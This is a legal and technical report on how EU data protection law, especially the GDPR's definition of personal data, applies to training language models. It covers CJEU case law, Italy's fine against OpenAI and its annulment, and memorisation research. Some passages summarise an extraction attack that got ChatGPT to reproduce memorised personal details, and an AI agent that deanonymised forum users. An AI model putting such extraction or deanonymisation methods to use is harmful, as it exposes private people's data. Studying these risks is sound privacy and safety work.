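# How legal definitions of personal data shape what AI models are trained on

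## What counts as personal data, and how a training corpus is built

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by predicting very large amounts of existing text, piece by piece. That text, together with any other data the model learns from, is its training corpus. Developers take much of the corpus from the public web, which is full of information about people, including their names, jobs, opinions, quarrels and illnesses. Developers also buy datasets, and some reuse users' conversations with their chatbots.

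The European Union's main data protection law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits what organisations may do with information about people. In May 2018 it replaced a 1995 directive but kept that directive's central concept, "personal data", nearly unchanged. If a text is personal data, a company needs a legal ground for using it, has to tell the people concerned, and has to deal with their requests to see, correct or delete it. If the text is not personal data, the GDPR does not apply, and any limits come from other law, such as copyright. A company assembling a training corpus therefore has to apply the definition before any other data protection rule.

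### The definition

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural ...". A natural person is a human being, as opposed to a company. Recital 27, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles, excludes dead people. The definition has not changed since 2016. One proposal to change it has failed, but attempts to revive it continue, according to Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026).

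The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interprets EU law for the national courts. Its main decision on the words "any information" and "relating to" is *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), which concerns an exam script. Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, had failed the same open-book exam four times. In 2010 he asked the professional body that ran it for all the personal data it held on him. The body sent him 17 documents but withheld the script, and Ireland's Data Protection Commissioner agreed that exam scripts would not generally be personal data.

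The Court held that Nowak's exam answers were personal data. "Any information" covers opinions and assessments as well as facts, and it need not be sensitive or private. Information relates to a person when its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. Nowak's answers were linked to him in all three ways. Their content showed what he knew and how he reasoned, the institute had collected them to judge him, and the result could decide whether he entered the profession. Any one of these links would have been enough. For instance, the price of a house is information about the house, but it also relates to the owner when a tax office uses it to work out what the owner owes.

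The CJEU also held that the examiner's comments related to both Nowak and the examiner, so one passage can be the personal data of several people at once. Most conversations on the web also contain personal data about more than one person. The Commissioner and the Irish government had objected that candidates would gain rights to access and correct their scripts. The Court did not narrow the definition for this reason, because how those rights apply depends on the material. Whether data are accurate depends on what they are for. A candidate cannot have a wrong answer corrected, because it accurately records what they did not know, but can have the error corrected if their script was filed under another candidate's name.

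This wide definition has critics. Purtova (2018), in *The law of everything*, argued that technology was moving towards a point where all information would be or contain personal data, and data protection law would apply to everything. Other scholars find the definition too narrow because it misses some kinds of profiling. For text that people write about themselves and each other, "any information" and "relating to" seldom exclude much, so the argument is nearly always about whether the person is identifiable.

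### Identifiable by whom?

A person is identifiable if someone can pick them out "directly or indirectly", by a name, a number, location data, an online identifier or some trait specific to them. Recital 26 requires considering all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify the person, whether by the controller (the organisation that decides why and how to process the data) or by someone else. These means include singling out, which is isolating one person from a group, even without learning their name. The cost of identification, the time it takes and the available technology all affect whether a means is reasonably likely to be used.

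A hospital that replaces its patients' names with codes and keeps the key in a separate, secure place has pseudonymised its records. Recital 26 of the GDPR treats such records as information on an identifiable person, because somebody with the key can still attach each record to a patient. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, such as a yearly count of the hospital's patients, from which nobody can reasonably identify anyone.

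Legal scholars disagreed about whether coded records are still personal data when a hospital gives them to someone else without the key. On the "objective" view, data are personal for every holder as long as anyone can link them to a person. On the "relative" view, the same records can be personal for the hospital and anonymous for the recipient, depending on each one's ability to make that link.

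The CJEU considered this disagreement in *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016). German federal institutions ran public websites that logged the pages visitors opened, their search terms, the time and their IP addresses, the numbers computers use to find each other on the internet. The institutions wanted the logs to fend off attacks and prosecute the attackers. The addresses were dynamic, so they changed with each connection, and only a visitor's internet provider could tell who had used which address when. Breyer sued to stop the storage. A German appeal court took the relative view and held that an address was personal data for the website's operator only if Breyer had revealed his identity during the visit.

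The CJEU began with the objective approach. The law covers means available to the controller or "any other person", so the identifying information need not all be "in the hands of one person". But the Court then looked at what this website operator could do. A means does not count if the law forbids the identification, or if it would take so much time, cost and manpower that the risk of identification is insignificant. German law barred internet providers from giving the names directly to website operators. After a cyberattack, however, an operator could apparently go to the competent authority, which could get the name from the internet provider. The Court held that this legal route was enough to make the IP address personal data for the website operator, provided the German court confirmed that the route existed.

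Both camps could cite the judgment. Its conclusion applies to one holder and the legal means open to that holder, which is relative reasoning. But it was enough that the holder could identify the person indirectly, through the authorities and a third company, whether or not anyone ever did so, and that supports the other camp. *Nowak* did little to settle the matter. The Court thought it irrelevant that the examiner marking the script might not know whose it was, but the institute that set the exam could easily match the candidate number to a name, so the script was personal data on either view.

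Regulators had already taken the stricter view in *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014). It came from the Article 29 Working Party, which brought together the national data protection authorities until the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) replaced it in 2018. The Working Party held that anonymisation had to be as permanent as erasure. It considered a dataset safe if nobody could single out a person's records, link two records about the same person, or infer one fact about a person from others with significant probability.

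Removing names is not enough to make data anonymous, as examples from the Article 29 Working Party show. In 2006 the internet company AOL released twenty million search queries by more than 650,000 users, replacing each user's ID with a number. People soon identified and located some of the users from their searches. Netflix published over 100 million film ratings by almost 500,000 customers after removing names and slightly altering some ratings. Researchers found that eight ratings, with dates accurate to within two weeks, were enough to isolate 99% of the customers' records.

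The opinion was even stricter about shared data. If an organisation strips the direct identifiers from records of individual journeys and passes them on, the records stay personal data "for any party" while the organisation, or anyone else, still has the originals. The data are anonymous only if the organisation deletes the originals and passes on aggregate figures, such as how much busier a route is on Mondays than on Tuesdays. This objective view is hard to reconcile with another passage of the same opinion, under which a third party may use an anonymised dataset free of data protection duties provided it cannot identify the people in it. Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *Identifiability, as a Data Risk*, reports that a fair number of consultants and practitioners concluded from the opinion that data are anonymous only if they are aggregated and the raw data are destroyed.

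A company that bought a pseudonymised dataset in 2022 could therefore get two answers about whether the GDPR applied to the data. The regulators' opinion suggested that it did, because the seller still had the key. A lawyer relying on the part of *Breyer* that took a relative approach could say that it did not, if the buyer had no lawful and practical way to get the key. The CJEU returned to the problem in *EDPS v SRB* in 2025.

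The reading of *Breyer* also matters to AI developers. According to Stalla-Bourdillon, the Court looked for a reference that distinguishes one person from others and for additional identifying information within reach of a relevant party. Whether that information was within reach depended on how the holder expected to use the data. The German websites kept logs so that attackers could be prosecuted, which involves finding out their names. A company that trains a language model usually has no wish to know who wrote a given post. This helps the company if expected use is the test, at least until its users start asking the model about particular people. It does not help under the Article 29 Working Party's approach, which treats the holder's intentions as irrelevant as long as the data are identifiable.

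Because the test includes cost and technology, its result for the same text can also change over time. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured how language models have changed the cost. They took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each user's posts, and the researchers had names, handles and other direct identifiers removed. An AI agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It correctly named 226, or 67%, and about nine in ten of its guesses were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

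These people were easier to identify than most, as Lermen and colleagues point out, because someone who links to a LinkedIn page isn't trying to hide their identity. On two smaller sets of Reddit users, the agent identified between 25% and 52%. It worked from each user's posting history, so the results apply less to someone who posted only once. Still, it is now hard to describe identifying an active forum user as a disproportionate effort "in terms of time, cost and manpower", the test in *Breyer*.

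### What the law asks of a company

The GDPR's duties fall mainly on the controller. A company that decides to train a model and chooses the data is the controller for that training, while a contractor that only cleans the data on the company's instructions is a processor. "Processing" covers almost anything done with data, including collecting, storing, altering, using and deleting it.

For each use the controller needs one of the six grounds in Article 6:

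- the person's consent;
- a contract with the person;
- a legal obligation;
- someone's vital interests;
- a task in the public interest;
- the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party, unless the person's own interests and rights outweigh them.

A company can hardly ask every author on the web for consent, and it has no contract with most of them. That leaves legitimate interest as the legal basis for scraped text. It depends on a balancing test, and the EDPB (2024) noted that one factor is whether people know their data are online at all.

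Special category data need more than an Article 6 ground. Article 9 forbids the processing of data that reveal, for example, a person's health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Exceptions include explicit consent and data that the person has "manifestly made public". How far the category extends in ordinary prose is unclear, since a mention of a clinic or a place of worship may reveal someone's health or religion. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines on legitimate interest, the answer depended on whether one could objectively infer sensitive information from the data, "irrespective of any intention of actually doing so". Korff (2024), a professor of international law, replied that this was not clear enough, particularly for data scraped to train AI models.

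Companies must also tell people how their data are used. Under Article 13, a company that collects data directly from a person must inform them at the time. Under Article 14, a company that gets the data elsewhere must notify the person within a reasonable period, at most a month, and include the source. It is excused if notifying people is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but it must then protect them in other ways, such as by publishing the information.

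Anyone can then ask a controller whether it is processing their data and obtain a copy (Article 15), have errors corrected (Article 16), and in certain cases have the data erased (Article 17), for example when the processing was unlawful. If the controller relies on legitimate interest, a person can object for reasons specific to their situation, and the controller must stop processing their data unless it shows compelling grounds that override theirs (Article 21). Article 11 limits some of these rights. A controller that doesn't need to identify people does not have to do so just to fulfil their rights. If it can show that it cannot identify someone, the rights of access, correction and erasure do not apply until that person supplies the missing details.

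Article 3 of the GDPR extends these rules beyond the EU's borders. A company with a branch or subsidiary in the Union is bound whenever it processes data in the context of that establishment's activities, wherever its servers are. A company with no European presence is bound if its processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the Union, even free of charge, or to monitoring their behaviour there. A website does not count as such an offer merely because Europeans can open it, but a chatbot with prices in euros and a page about its European customers very probably does. A developer that scraped European forums for a model it never offered in Europe would have a better argument that the rules do not apply to it, provided it was not also tracking or profiling the people who wrote there.

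The GDPR still applies to personal data that is publicly available, because its definition of personal data has no exception for published information. Article 14 even requires a controller to state whether the data came from publicly accessible sources, which would be pointless if such data were exempt. The exception for data "manifestly made public" lifts only the extra ban on processing special category data, and only where the person concerned made the data public. A company relying on this exception still needs a legal basis under Article 6.

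### One forum post on its way into a model

Suppose a user called tuinfluiter58 writes on an open Dutch gardening forum: "Since my Parkinson's diagnosis I can't grip the secateurs. Does anyone in Zwolle know a lighter pair?" The post relates to its author and concerns health. It doesn't include a real name, but it does include a username, a town, an illness and perhaps a year of birth, and the forum shows the same username above all the author's other posts. The forum's operator probably also holds an email address, which on the objective view is enough to make the post personal data for everyone. On the relative view, it depends on what the AI company could do to identify the author, and it could do quite a lot with a copy of the forum and a search engine. A cautious company would assume that the post is personal data.

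Building a corpus starts with crawling. A crawler is a program that fetches a web page, stores its text and code, and follows its links to fetch more pages. Some developers run their own crawlers, and others start from archives such as Common Crawl, which a non-profit of the same name publishes. Collection and storage already count as processing, so the company needs its legal ground at this stage, before anyone has decided whether to keep the post. It also needs an exception to process the information about the author's illness. The author wrote about it on an open forum, so the company could argue that it was "manifestly made public". If a neighbour had mentioned the diagnosis instead, that exception would be unavailable, and a crawler cannot reliably distinguish the two cases. The company also has a duty to inform the author, but it has no address for tuinfluiter58. It will probably claim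 that contacting the author would take disproportionate effort and put a general notice on its own website, where the author is unlikely to see it.

Next the company cleans what it has collected. Software removes menus and advertisements, sorts pages by language, and discards text that looks like spam or gibberish. Many developers also search for email addresses, telephone numbers and similar details, and delete or mask them. Even if the username is removed too, the post is not anonymous by the 2014 standard, because the forum and the company's own raw crawl still contain the original. The claim that it is anonymous is weak even on the relative view while the wording survives, since anyone who pastes the sentence about the secateurs into a search engine may find the page it came from. The Article 29 Working Party added that anonymising data is itself a form of processing, so a company cannot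 make an unlawful collection lawful by cleaning the data afterwards.

Deduplication removes repeated text. A program computes a short numerical fingerprint for each document or passage and drops those whose fingerprints match or nearly match. Our post may exist in several copies, because other users quoted it in their replies and another site mirrored the whole forum. Developers remove duplicates mainly to save computation and improve the model, but doing so also helps privacy, because models are more likely to memorise passages that appear many times in their training data. If tuinfluiter58 deletes the post, the copy that survived deduplication stays in the corpus, and it may have come from the mirror site, under an address the author has never heard of. When a forum has to erase a post that it made public, Article 17(2) obliges it to take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that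 the author wants their copies erased, but it can only tell them if it knows who they are. A reply that quotes the post is even harder to erase, because it is also the personal data of the person who wrote the reply.

In the mixing stage, the developer decides how much of each source goes into the training data. Good reference works may be included several times and forum chatter only in part. Mixing places the post in the same collection as local newspapers, club newsletters and professional profiles, any of which might mention a gardener from Zwolle with Parkinson's. The risk that the post could be connected to such sources is called linkability, and it weakens the relative argument for large developers in particular. A small firm with one coded dataset may lack the means to identify anyone, whereas a company with a copy of much of the web already has a good part of the additional information.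 The developer's choice of proportions is also subject to data minimisation, the principle in Article 5 that a controller should use no more personal data than its purpose needs. The developer has to be able to explain why a model needs posts about people's illnesses, or why it would be impractical to leave them out.

The next step is training, in which the program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and has the model guess each token from the ones before it. After each batch of guesses, the program slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what the model will produce. Using the post this way is processing, like the earlier steps, but training also produces something new, the finished model. The model contains no file with the post in it, yet experiments since 2020 have recovered some training passages word for word. If the parameters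 hold personal data, a request for erasure concerns the model as well as the corpus. If they do not, the company may be able to pass the model on without the GDPR applying to it, though the company is still responsible for the corpus, which it may well want to keep for the next model.

### Licensed data, chats and synthetic text

Developers can also obtain text by contract, for example by buying access to a forum's or publisher's archive. The contract settles the copyright between them but does not give the developer a legal basis under Article 6. For the forum, the sale is a new use of posts it collected to run a discussion board. Unless it can rely on consent or a specific law, it must check under Article 6(4) whether the new purpose is compatible with the old one, considering the context in which people posted and any special category data. A seller's own inability to identify anyone does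 not necessarily mean that the data is not personal. As Stalla-Bourdillon recounts, the CJEU held in *Scania* (2023) that a vehicle identification number is personal data for repairers who can reasonably link it to a person, and indirectly also for the manufacturer that supplies it.

When a company collects users' chats with its own products, it knows who many of the users are because they have accounts. Their identifiability is therefore seldom in doubt, and the company can inform them directly under Article 13. But users also tell chatbots about other people. Someone who asks how to care for a mother with dementia, for example, discloses the mother's health data, though she has neither consented to this nor made the data public.

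Synthetic text, which developers generate with one model to train another, may avoid the use of personal data when it consists of arithmetic exercises, but this is less clear when it describes the world. A model that has learned about real people can write about them, and information does not have to be true to count as personal data. An invented scandal about a real mayor relates to the mayor as much as an accurate report does, and the right to rectification exists to correct such errors.

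## The first enforcement: Italy and ChatGPT, 2023 to 2026

On 20 March 2023, less than four months after the American company OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, a software error showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. The error may also have exposed some paying subscribers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their payment cards. Press reports of the error led Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, to open an investigation, which quickly expanded to include the text OpenAI had used for training. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), its decision fining OpenAI, is the fullest account of the case.

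### The emergency order and its conditions

On 30 March 2023 the Garante's president ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI closed ChatGPT to Italian users. The Garante gave four reasons. OpenAI had not properly informed its users, or the other people whose data it had collected. It had no legal basis for using personal data to train its models. Some of what ChatGPT stated about people was false, so OpenAI was processing inaccurate data. And nothing kept children under 13 off the service, although it was not meant for them.

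On 11 April the Garante offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions. OpenAI had to explain on its website, to both users and non-users of ChatGPT, how it trained its models, and show users the explanation before they registered. It also had to give both groups a tool for objecting to the use of their data in training. People whom ChatGPT described inaccurately had to be able to get the data corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. The remaining conditions covered age checks, an information campaign in the Italian media, and the legal ground for training on users' data. For the legal ground, OpenAI had to remove any reference to its contract with users and choose either consent or legitimate interest.

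OpenAI reported on 28 April that it had met the conditions then due, and chose legitimate interest as its legal basis. It published a notice about training and gave Europeans a form for objecting and requesting deletion. Before the Garante intervened, OpenAI had let users opt out of training on their chats but had given non-users no similar option. New users now had to enter a date of birth, and those aged 13 to 17 had to confirm that a parent had agreed. OpenAI promised only further research into correcting personal data and an email address for correction requests. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that the Garante let the service resume. That autumn OpenAI hired an outside firm, Yoti, to check Italian users' ages.

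The Garante also asked how OpenAI had built the corpus. The company replied that over 99% of its pre-training data came from public sources such as Common Crawl, and the rest from licensed or internally produced datasets. It left out social media pages that require a login and sites with large volumes of personal data. But it argued that it could not exclude personal information altogether, because a model needs such information to learn how language works and to understand users' questions.

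OpenAI therefore did not defend the corpus as anonymous. The two sides did argue over the word in OpenAI's privacy policy, which had mentioned "anonymised or de-identified" information as if the terms were interchangeable. The Garante objected that de-identification, unlike anonymisation, is reversible. OpenAI conceded that it meant information that was not fully anonymised and was therefore still personal.

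### What the fine was for

The Garante notified OpenAI of the alleged infringements in January 2024, held a hearing in April, and adopted its decision on 2 November. On 20 December it announced a fine of €15 million, about 1.58% of OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) described the fine as the first under the GDPR for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content.

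| Subject | What the Garante decided | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ground for training | OpenAI could not show that it had chosen one before launch | €9 million, together with the next two |
| Notices | Users and non-users did not learn that OpenAI trained models on their data | Included above |
| Age checks | OpenAI had none at registration before 30 March 2023 | Included above |
| Information campaign | OpenAI did not agree it with the Garante, and it was too limited | €5.68 million |
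| Data breach | OpenAI reported the March 2023 leak to the Irish authority instead of the Garante | €320,000 |
| Validity of legitimate interest | Referred to Ireland | None |
| False statements in output | Referred to Ireland | None |

More than a third of the fine was for running a publicity campaign without first agreeing its content with the Garante. The campaign consisted of a newspaper interview with OpenAI's chief technology officer, notices in two newspapers, a web page and a video. The breach that had started the investigation accounted for about 2% of the fine. It had potentially affected 440 people in Italy, and OpenAI had reported it within the 72-hour limit, though to an authority that was not yet responsible for the company.

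The Garante's finding on the legal ground for training was a failure of accountability, the principle in Article 5(2) that a controller must be able to prove that it complies. Some summaries describe the finding more broadly. ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, calls it "the lack of a legal basis for the training". OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 but did not finish the first draft of its legitimate-interest assessment until 24 February 2023. If it had written an adequate assessment before launch, the finding would have been hard to make about the same corpus. The Garante sent Ireland the separate question of whether legitimate interest could justify the training.

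The Garante did not rule on the original collection of the text either. OpenAI argued that the GDPR did not yet apply when it gathered its web data, because it had no European office and offered no service in Europe. It said the regulation began to apply only once Europeans had discovered ChatGPT and started to use it. The Garante rejected this second point because offering a service is an act of the company, and OpenAI had put a free, easy-to-use product online for the whole world. But it accepted that the GDPR began to apply at the launch, and dated the infringement from that day. It did not decide whether a company may crawl European websites before it has any European customers, which is how most developers would start.

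To show that it had informed people, OpenAI pointed to more than 170 posts, research papers and articles in which it had explained its work since 2016. The Garante saw no reason why ordinary people, least of all those who did not use ChatGPT, would have looked for them. It added that this defence was hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that the chatbot's popularity had come as a surprise. The Garante's reliance on Article 13 is a weakness in this part of the decision, because scraped text fits better under Article 14, which covers data not obtained from the person concerned. OpenAI cited the exceptions in Article 14 in its appeal, but the court did not rule on them.

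### Why the Rome court annulled the fine

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. In March 2025 a judge suspended payment on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full €15 million. On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome (2026) annulled the decision on the first ground alone, that the Garante had no longer been the competent authority.

The GDPR has a "one-stop-shop" for processing that affects people in several member states. If a company has its main or only European establishment in one of them, that country's authority takes the lead and coordinates with the others. Without such an establishment, each national authority can act on its own territory. OpenAI had no establishment in the Union when the Garante first intervened. It set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and on 15 February 2024 the Irish Data Protection Commission told OpenAI that it recognised the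 subsidiary as the company's European establishment. By then the Garante had opened formal proceedings, but its decision was still almost nine months away.

The Garante had tried to address this by dividing the case. It kept the infringements that it considered complete before 15 February 2024, such as the late choice of a legal ground, and sent Ireland those that were still continuing. Both sides relied on a 2019 opinion in which the EDPB said that if a company acquires a European establishment during an investigation, the pending proceedings move to the new lead authority. The Garante argued that this applied only to continuing infringements, because the EDPB had described the issue as mainly concerning those.

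The Court of Rome read "mainly" differently. It reasoned that a change of establishment is more likely to occur during a long infringement, but that the word does not exclude completed ones. In its view, the test is whether an authority has already taken a final decision when the change occurs. The court also objected that the Garante's test would require a judge to examine the merits of an infringement to determine who was allowed to examine them. Other national authorities that had opened cases against OpenAI had passed their files to Ireland.

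The court's test is easier to apply, since the date of a decision is clearer than the date an infringement ended. But it lets a company launch a product without a European base, then move the case to an authority in a country of its choice by establishing a base there before the investigation ends. In *Establish, Then Escape* (2026), the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga find the court's reasoning unpersuasive and warn of a gap in enforcement for the period around a launch. They suggest that the CJEU may have to settle the point. The size of the gap depends on whether the Irish authority pursues the same infringements, which it can still do. ADVANT Nctm presumes that it will.

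The court did not consider the other nine grounds, so it did not rule on the Garante's findings about training, notices, age checks or the breach. An appeal was still possible when the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) appeared the day after the ruling. Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*, a timeline of the case, had no later entry in late November 2026, though that does not rule out an appeal.

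### False statements about real people

The complaint about inaccuracy, one of the four grounds of the emergency order, never led to a ruling in Italy. The Garante classed it as a continuing infringement, because OpenAI was still changing its models to reduce errors, and referred it to Ireland with the rest of the file.

Meanwhile noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, brought two complaints on the same subject. The first, filed with the Austrian authority in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. He asked OpenAI to correct or erase it. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date, and that it could block answers to questions containing his name, but this would also block everything else about him. noyb also complained that OpenAI had not properly answered his request for access to the data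 and its sources.

The second complaint, in March 2025, went to the authority in Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is not in the EU. When a Norwegian man asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened, but the answer gave the correct number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. OpenAI responded that the complaint concerned an older version of ChatGPT and that it had since added web search. noyb acknowledged that the newer version no longer repeated the story, but argued that the false information could still be in the model.

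The Austrian authority passed the first complaint to Ireland, where the Data Protection Commission was still handling it in March 2025. For the second complaint, noyb tried to avoid a transfer to Ireland by naming OpenAI's American company, which it considered responsible for the product. Neither complaint had led to a fine by March 2026. That month, the Cross-Border Data Forum counted only one fine for generative AI in Europe, which the Rome court had just annulled.

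These cases are difficult because the GDPR's rules on accuracy were written with stored records in mind. Article 16 gives people a right to correction, and Article 5(1)(d) requires a controller to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. If a bank has the wrong date of birth on file, an employee changes the entry, and everyone who consults the file afterwards sees the right one. A language model generates a new answer each time, so it may give the right date to one user and a wrong one to the next, and correcting one answer does not fix the others. Correcting the training data may not help either, because it may not contain the false statement. A model can generate a false murder story by combining a real name with patterns from crime reports about other people.

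At its hearing before the Garante, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT does not work from a database. It said the model consists of numbers and code, and tends to follow each word with the most probable next one. OpenAI added that it had warned users about errors since launch, and that no language model can be completely accurate. It said it was improving accuracy to make ChatGPT more useful, not because people should rely on it for facts. If someone reported a false statement about themselves, OpenAI said it would try to correct the statement through further training and, if that failed, filter the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers.

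The technical part of this reply is right, but the GDPR still applies to the answers because false information about a real person is also personal data. OpenAI's stronger argument is about purpose. Under *Nowak*, accuracy depends on what the data are for, so a wrong birth date might not count as inaccurate if ChatGPT's purpose is only to produce plausible text.

A task force of the EDPB considered this argument in May 2024. According to the Garante, the task force accepted that OpenAI processes data to train a model, not necessarily to provide accurate facts, but noted that users are likely to take the answers as accurate. OpenAI therefore had to explain clearly how the system produces text and how unreliable the results can be, but such warnings did not release it from the accuracy principle. This seems the better view, because a company that sells a product for answering questions can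 hardly define its purpose so narrowly that no answer could be wrong. The task force did not explain what would count as a successful correction. No developer can promise that a model will never repeat an error. If reasonable steps are enough, someone has to decide whether they include retraining, filtering or web search, which at least bases the answer on a page that its publisher can correct.

### What the case left open

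The lasting results of the Italian case are mostly practical. OpenAI had to tell non-users that it trained on their data and give them a way to object, and it committed to legitimate interest as its legal ground. The Rome judgment limits how far another national authority could take similar action. Now that OpenAI has a recognised establishment in Ireland, authorities in other countries generally cannot fine it for processing that affects people across Europe, though they can still order urgent provisional measures under Article 66.

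Nobody in the Italian proceedings decided whether legitimate interest justifies training on scraped text, or whether a model that consists only of numbers, as OpenAI describes its own, can contain personal data. The Irish authority had already put both questions to the EDPB, which published its opinion in December 2024, two days before the Garante announced its fine.

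## What language models memorise about people: experiments from 2020 to 2026

Language models such as OpenAI's can reproduce some training passages word for word, including people's names, addresses and telephone numbers. This is possible even though OpenAI's model, as the company told the Garante, consists of numbers and code, not a database. Since 2020 researchers have measured how often models do this, which passages they reproduce and what makes reproduction more likely.

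### Why training leaves passages behind

A language model gets better at predicting most text by learning general patterns, such as the kind of word that tends to follow "she was admitted to". No general pattern determines which digits follow "My phone number is", so the model can predict them only if its parameters retain them. Each time the passage appears in training, the parameters change slightly to make those digits more probable, and after enough repetitions they may become the most probable continuation.

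The strictest definition of memorisation counts only verbatim reproduction. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tests for this by giving a model some words from its training data and checking whether it produces exactly the words that came next. The model picks the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always produces the same output. If the corpus contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with that number, the number counts as memorised.

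Approximate memorisation also counts copies with small differences, such as one changed word. Many chatbots pick each token partly at random, favouring the more probable ones, so the same prompt can give different answers. Probabilistic memorisation therefore measures how likely the model is to produce the passage in a given number of attempts.

### GPT-2 and ChatGPT

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues gave an early demonstration that a language model can reproduce text from its training data. They used GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had trained on web pages linked from Reddit. The researchers generated 600,000 short texts with the model, ranked them by statistical signs of memorisation, and searched the web for 1,800 of the highest-ranked. OpenAI then checked these against the training data.

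The researchers confirmed 604 memorised passages in GPT-2's outputs. Most were news, error logs, licences and other text that is common on the web. But 46 contained the names of individuals outside the news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them belonging to private individuals. Together, these two groups make up about 13% of the passages, if they don't overlap. The count is a poor guide to how much GPT-2 had memorised in total, because the researchers examined so few of its outputs.

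In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues tested ChatGPT in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT further to hold conversations, and this seemed to have suppressed memorised text. In a first test, only 0.02% of the tokens it produced belonged to long copied passages, against 0.85% for a related OpenAI model without the chat training. They then found a type of prompt that got around the chat training, and for $200 they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters.

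They also searched 15,000 of ChatGPT's outputs for personal details such as email addresses, telephone numbers and birthdays, and found that 16.9% contained memorised details. Among the outputs that appeared to contain personal details, the details were real in 85.8%. These outputs came from a deliberate attack, and an ordinary user would have seen far fewer personal details. But the chat training had only hidden the memorised passages, so a developer that relied on the first test would have wrongly concluded that they were gone.

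### Model size, repetition and prompt length

To find out what makes memorisation more likely, Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models, because its training data, the Pile, is a public collection of 825 gigabytes of text. They gave each model the start of a passage from the Pile and checked whether it produced the next 50 tokens exactly.

Larger models memorised more, with each tenfold increase in parameters adding 19 percentage points to the share of passages that a model could complete. Passages were also easier to extract when they occurred more often in the training data or when the prompt was longer. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, completed 33% of the passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after 450.

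These percentages are high because Carlini and colleagues deliberately filled their sample with repeated passages. They estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of the Pile as a whole. To check whether the models were just good at guessing, they gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different text. It completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size.

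These results mean that a signature under hundreds of forum posts is at much greater risk than a remark someone made once. The effect of prompt length is less worrying than it looks, because anyone who can supply the 450 tokens before a telephone number probably already has the page it appears on.

### How many attempts a test allows

Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of outputting a particular telephone number each time someone enters a certain prompt. The chance that the number never appears in 1,000 independent attempts is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so the chance that it appears at least once is about 63%.

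| Attempts | Chance of seeing the number at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | 95.0% |

An auditor who makes one attempt will miss this number 999 times out of 1,000. An auditor testing 1,000 such numbers could expect to find one of them with a single attempt at each, but about 632 with 1,000 attempts at each. The usual verbatim test might never find any, however often the auditor repeated it, because it always takes the most probable token. If a single correct digit is only the second most probable, the model gives the same wrong number every time. A probability of 0.001 is still far above chance, since a random guess at seven digits succeeds once in ten million.

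Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, turned this reasoning into a general measure. If a model produces a passage with probability q in one attempt, someone who wants to see it at least once with probability p needs n attempts, where

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

The researcher can calculate q by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each token in the passage, without running the prompt thousands of times. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the same formula to models that fill in a text over several steps instead of writing it from left to right.

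Hayes and colleagues applied the measure to Pythia, a family of open research models also trained on the Pile. They tested 10,000 passages from the Pile's collection of emails from Enron, a collapsed American energy company. The 2.8-billion-parameter model completed 1.3% of the passages in the usual one-attempt test and up to 9.04% with enough attempts. For the 12-billion-parameter model, the figures were 3.07% and 16.07%. The gap between the two tests was also wider for telephone numbers that occurred more often in the corpus.

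With so many attempts, a model might produce the right text by accident. To check this, Hayes and colleagues ran the same test on emails that the 2.8-billion-parameter model had never seen. Of these emails, 0.3% had at least a 90% chance of appearing within 500,000 attempts, compared with 4.4% of the Enron passages, so accidental matches explain little of the result.

The one-attempt test can also overstate the risk. If a service allows each user only a few attempts, many passages that the test counts as extractable will probably not appear. Hayes and colleagues set no general limit for n and p, because a leaked medical detail matters more than a leaked cliché. EU law requires assessing whether the likelihood of obtaining personal data is insignificant, but it does not set a number either.

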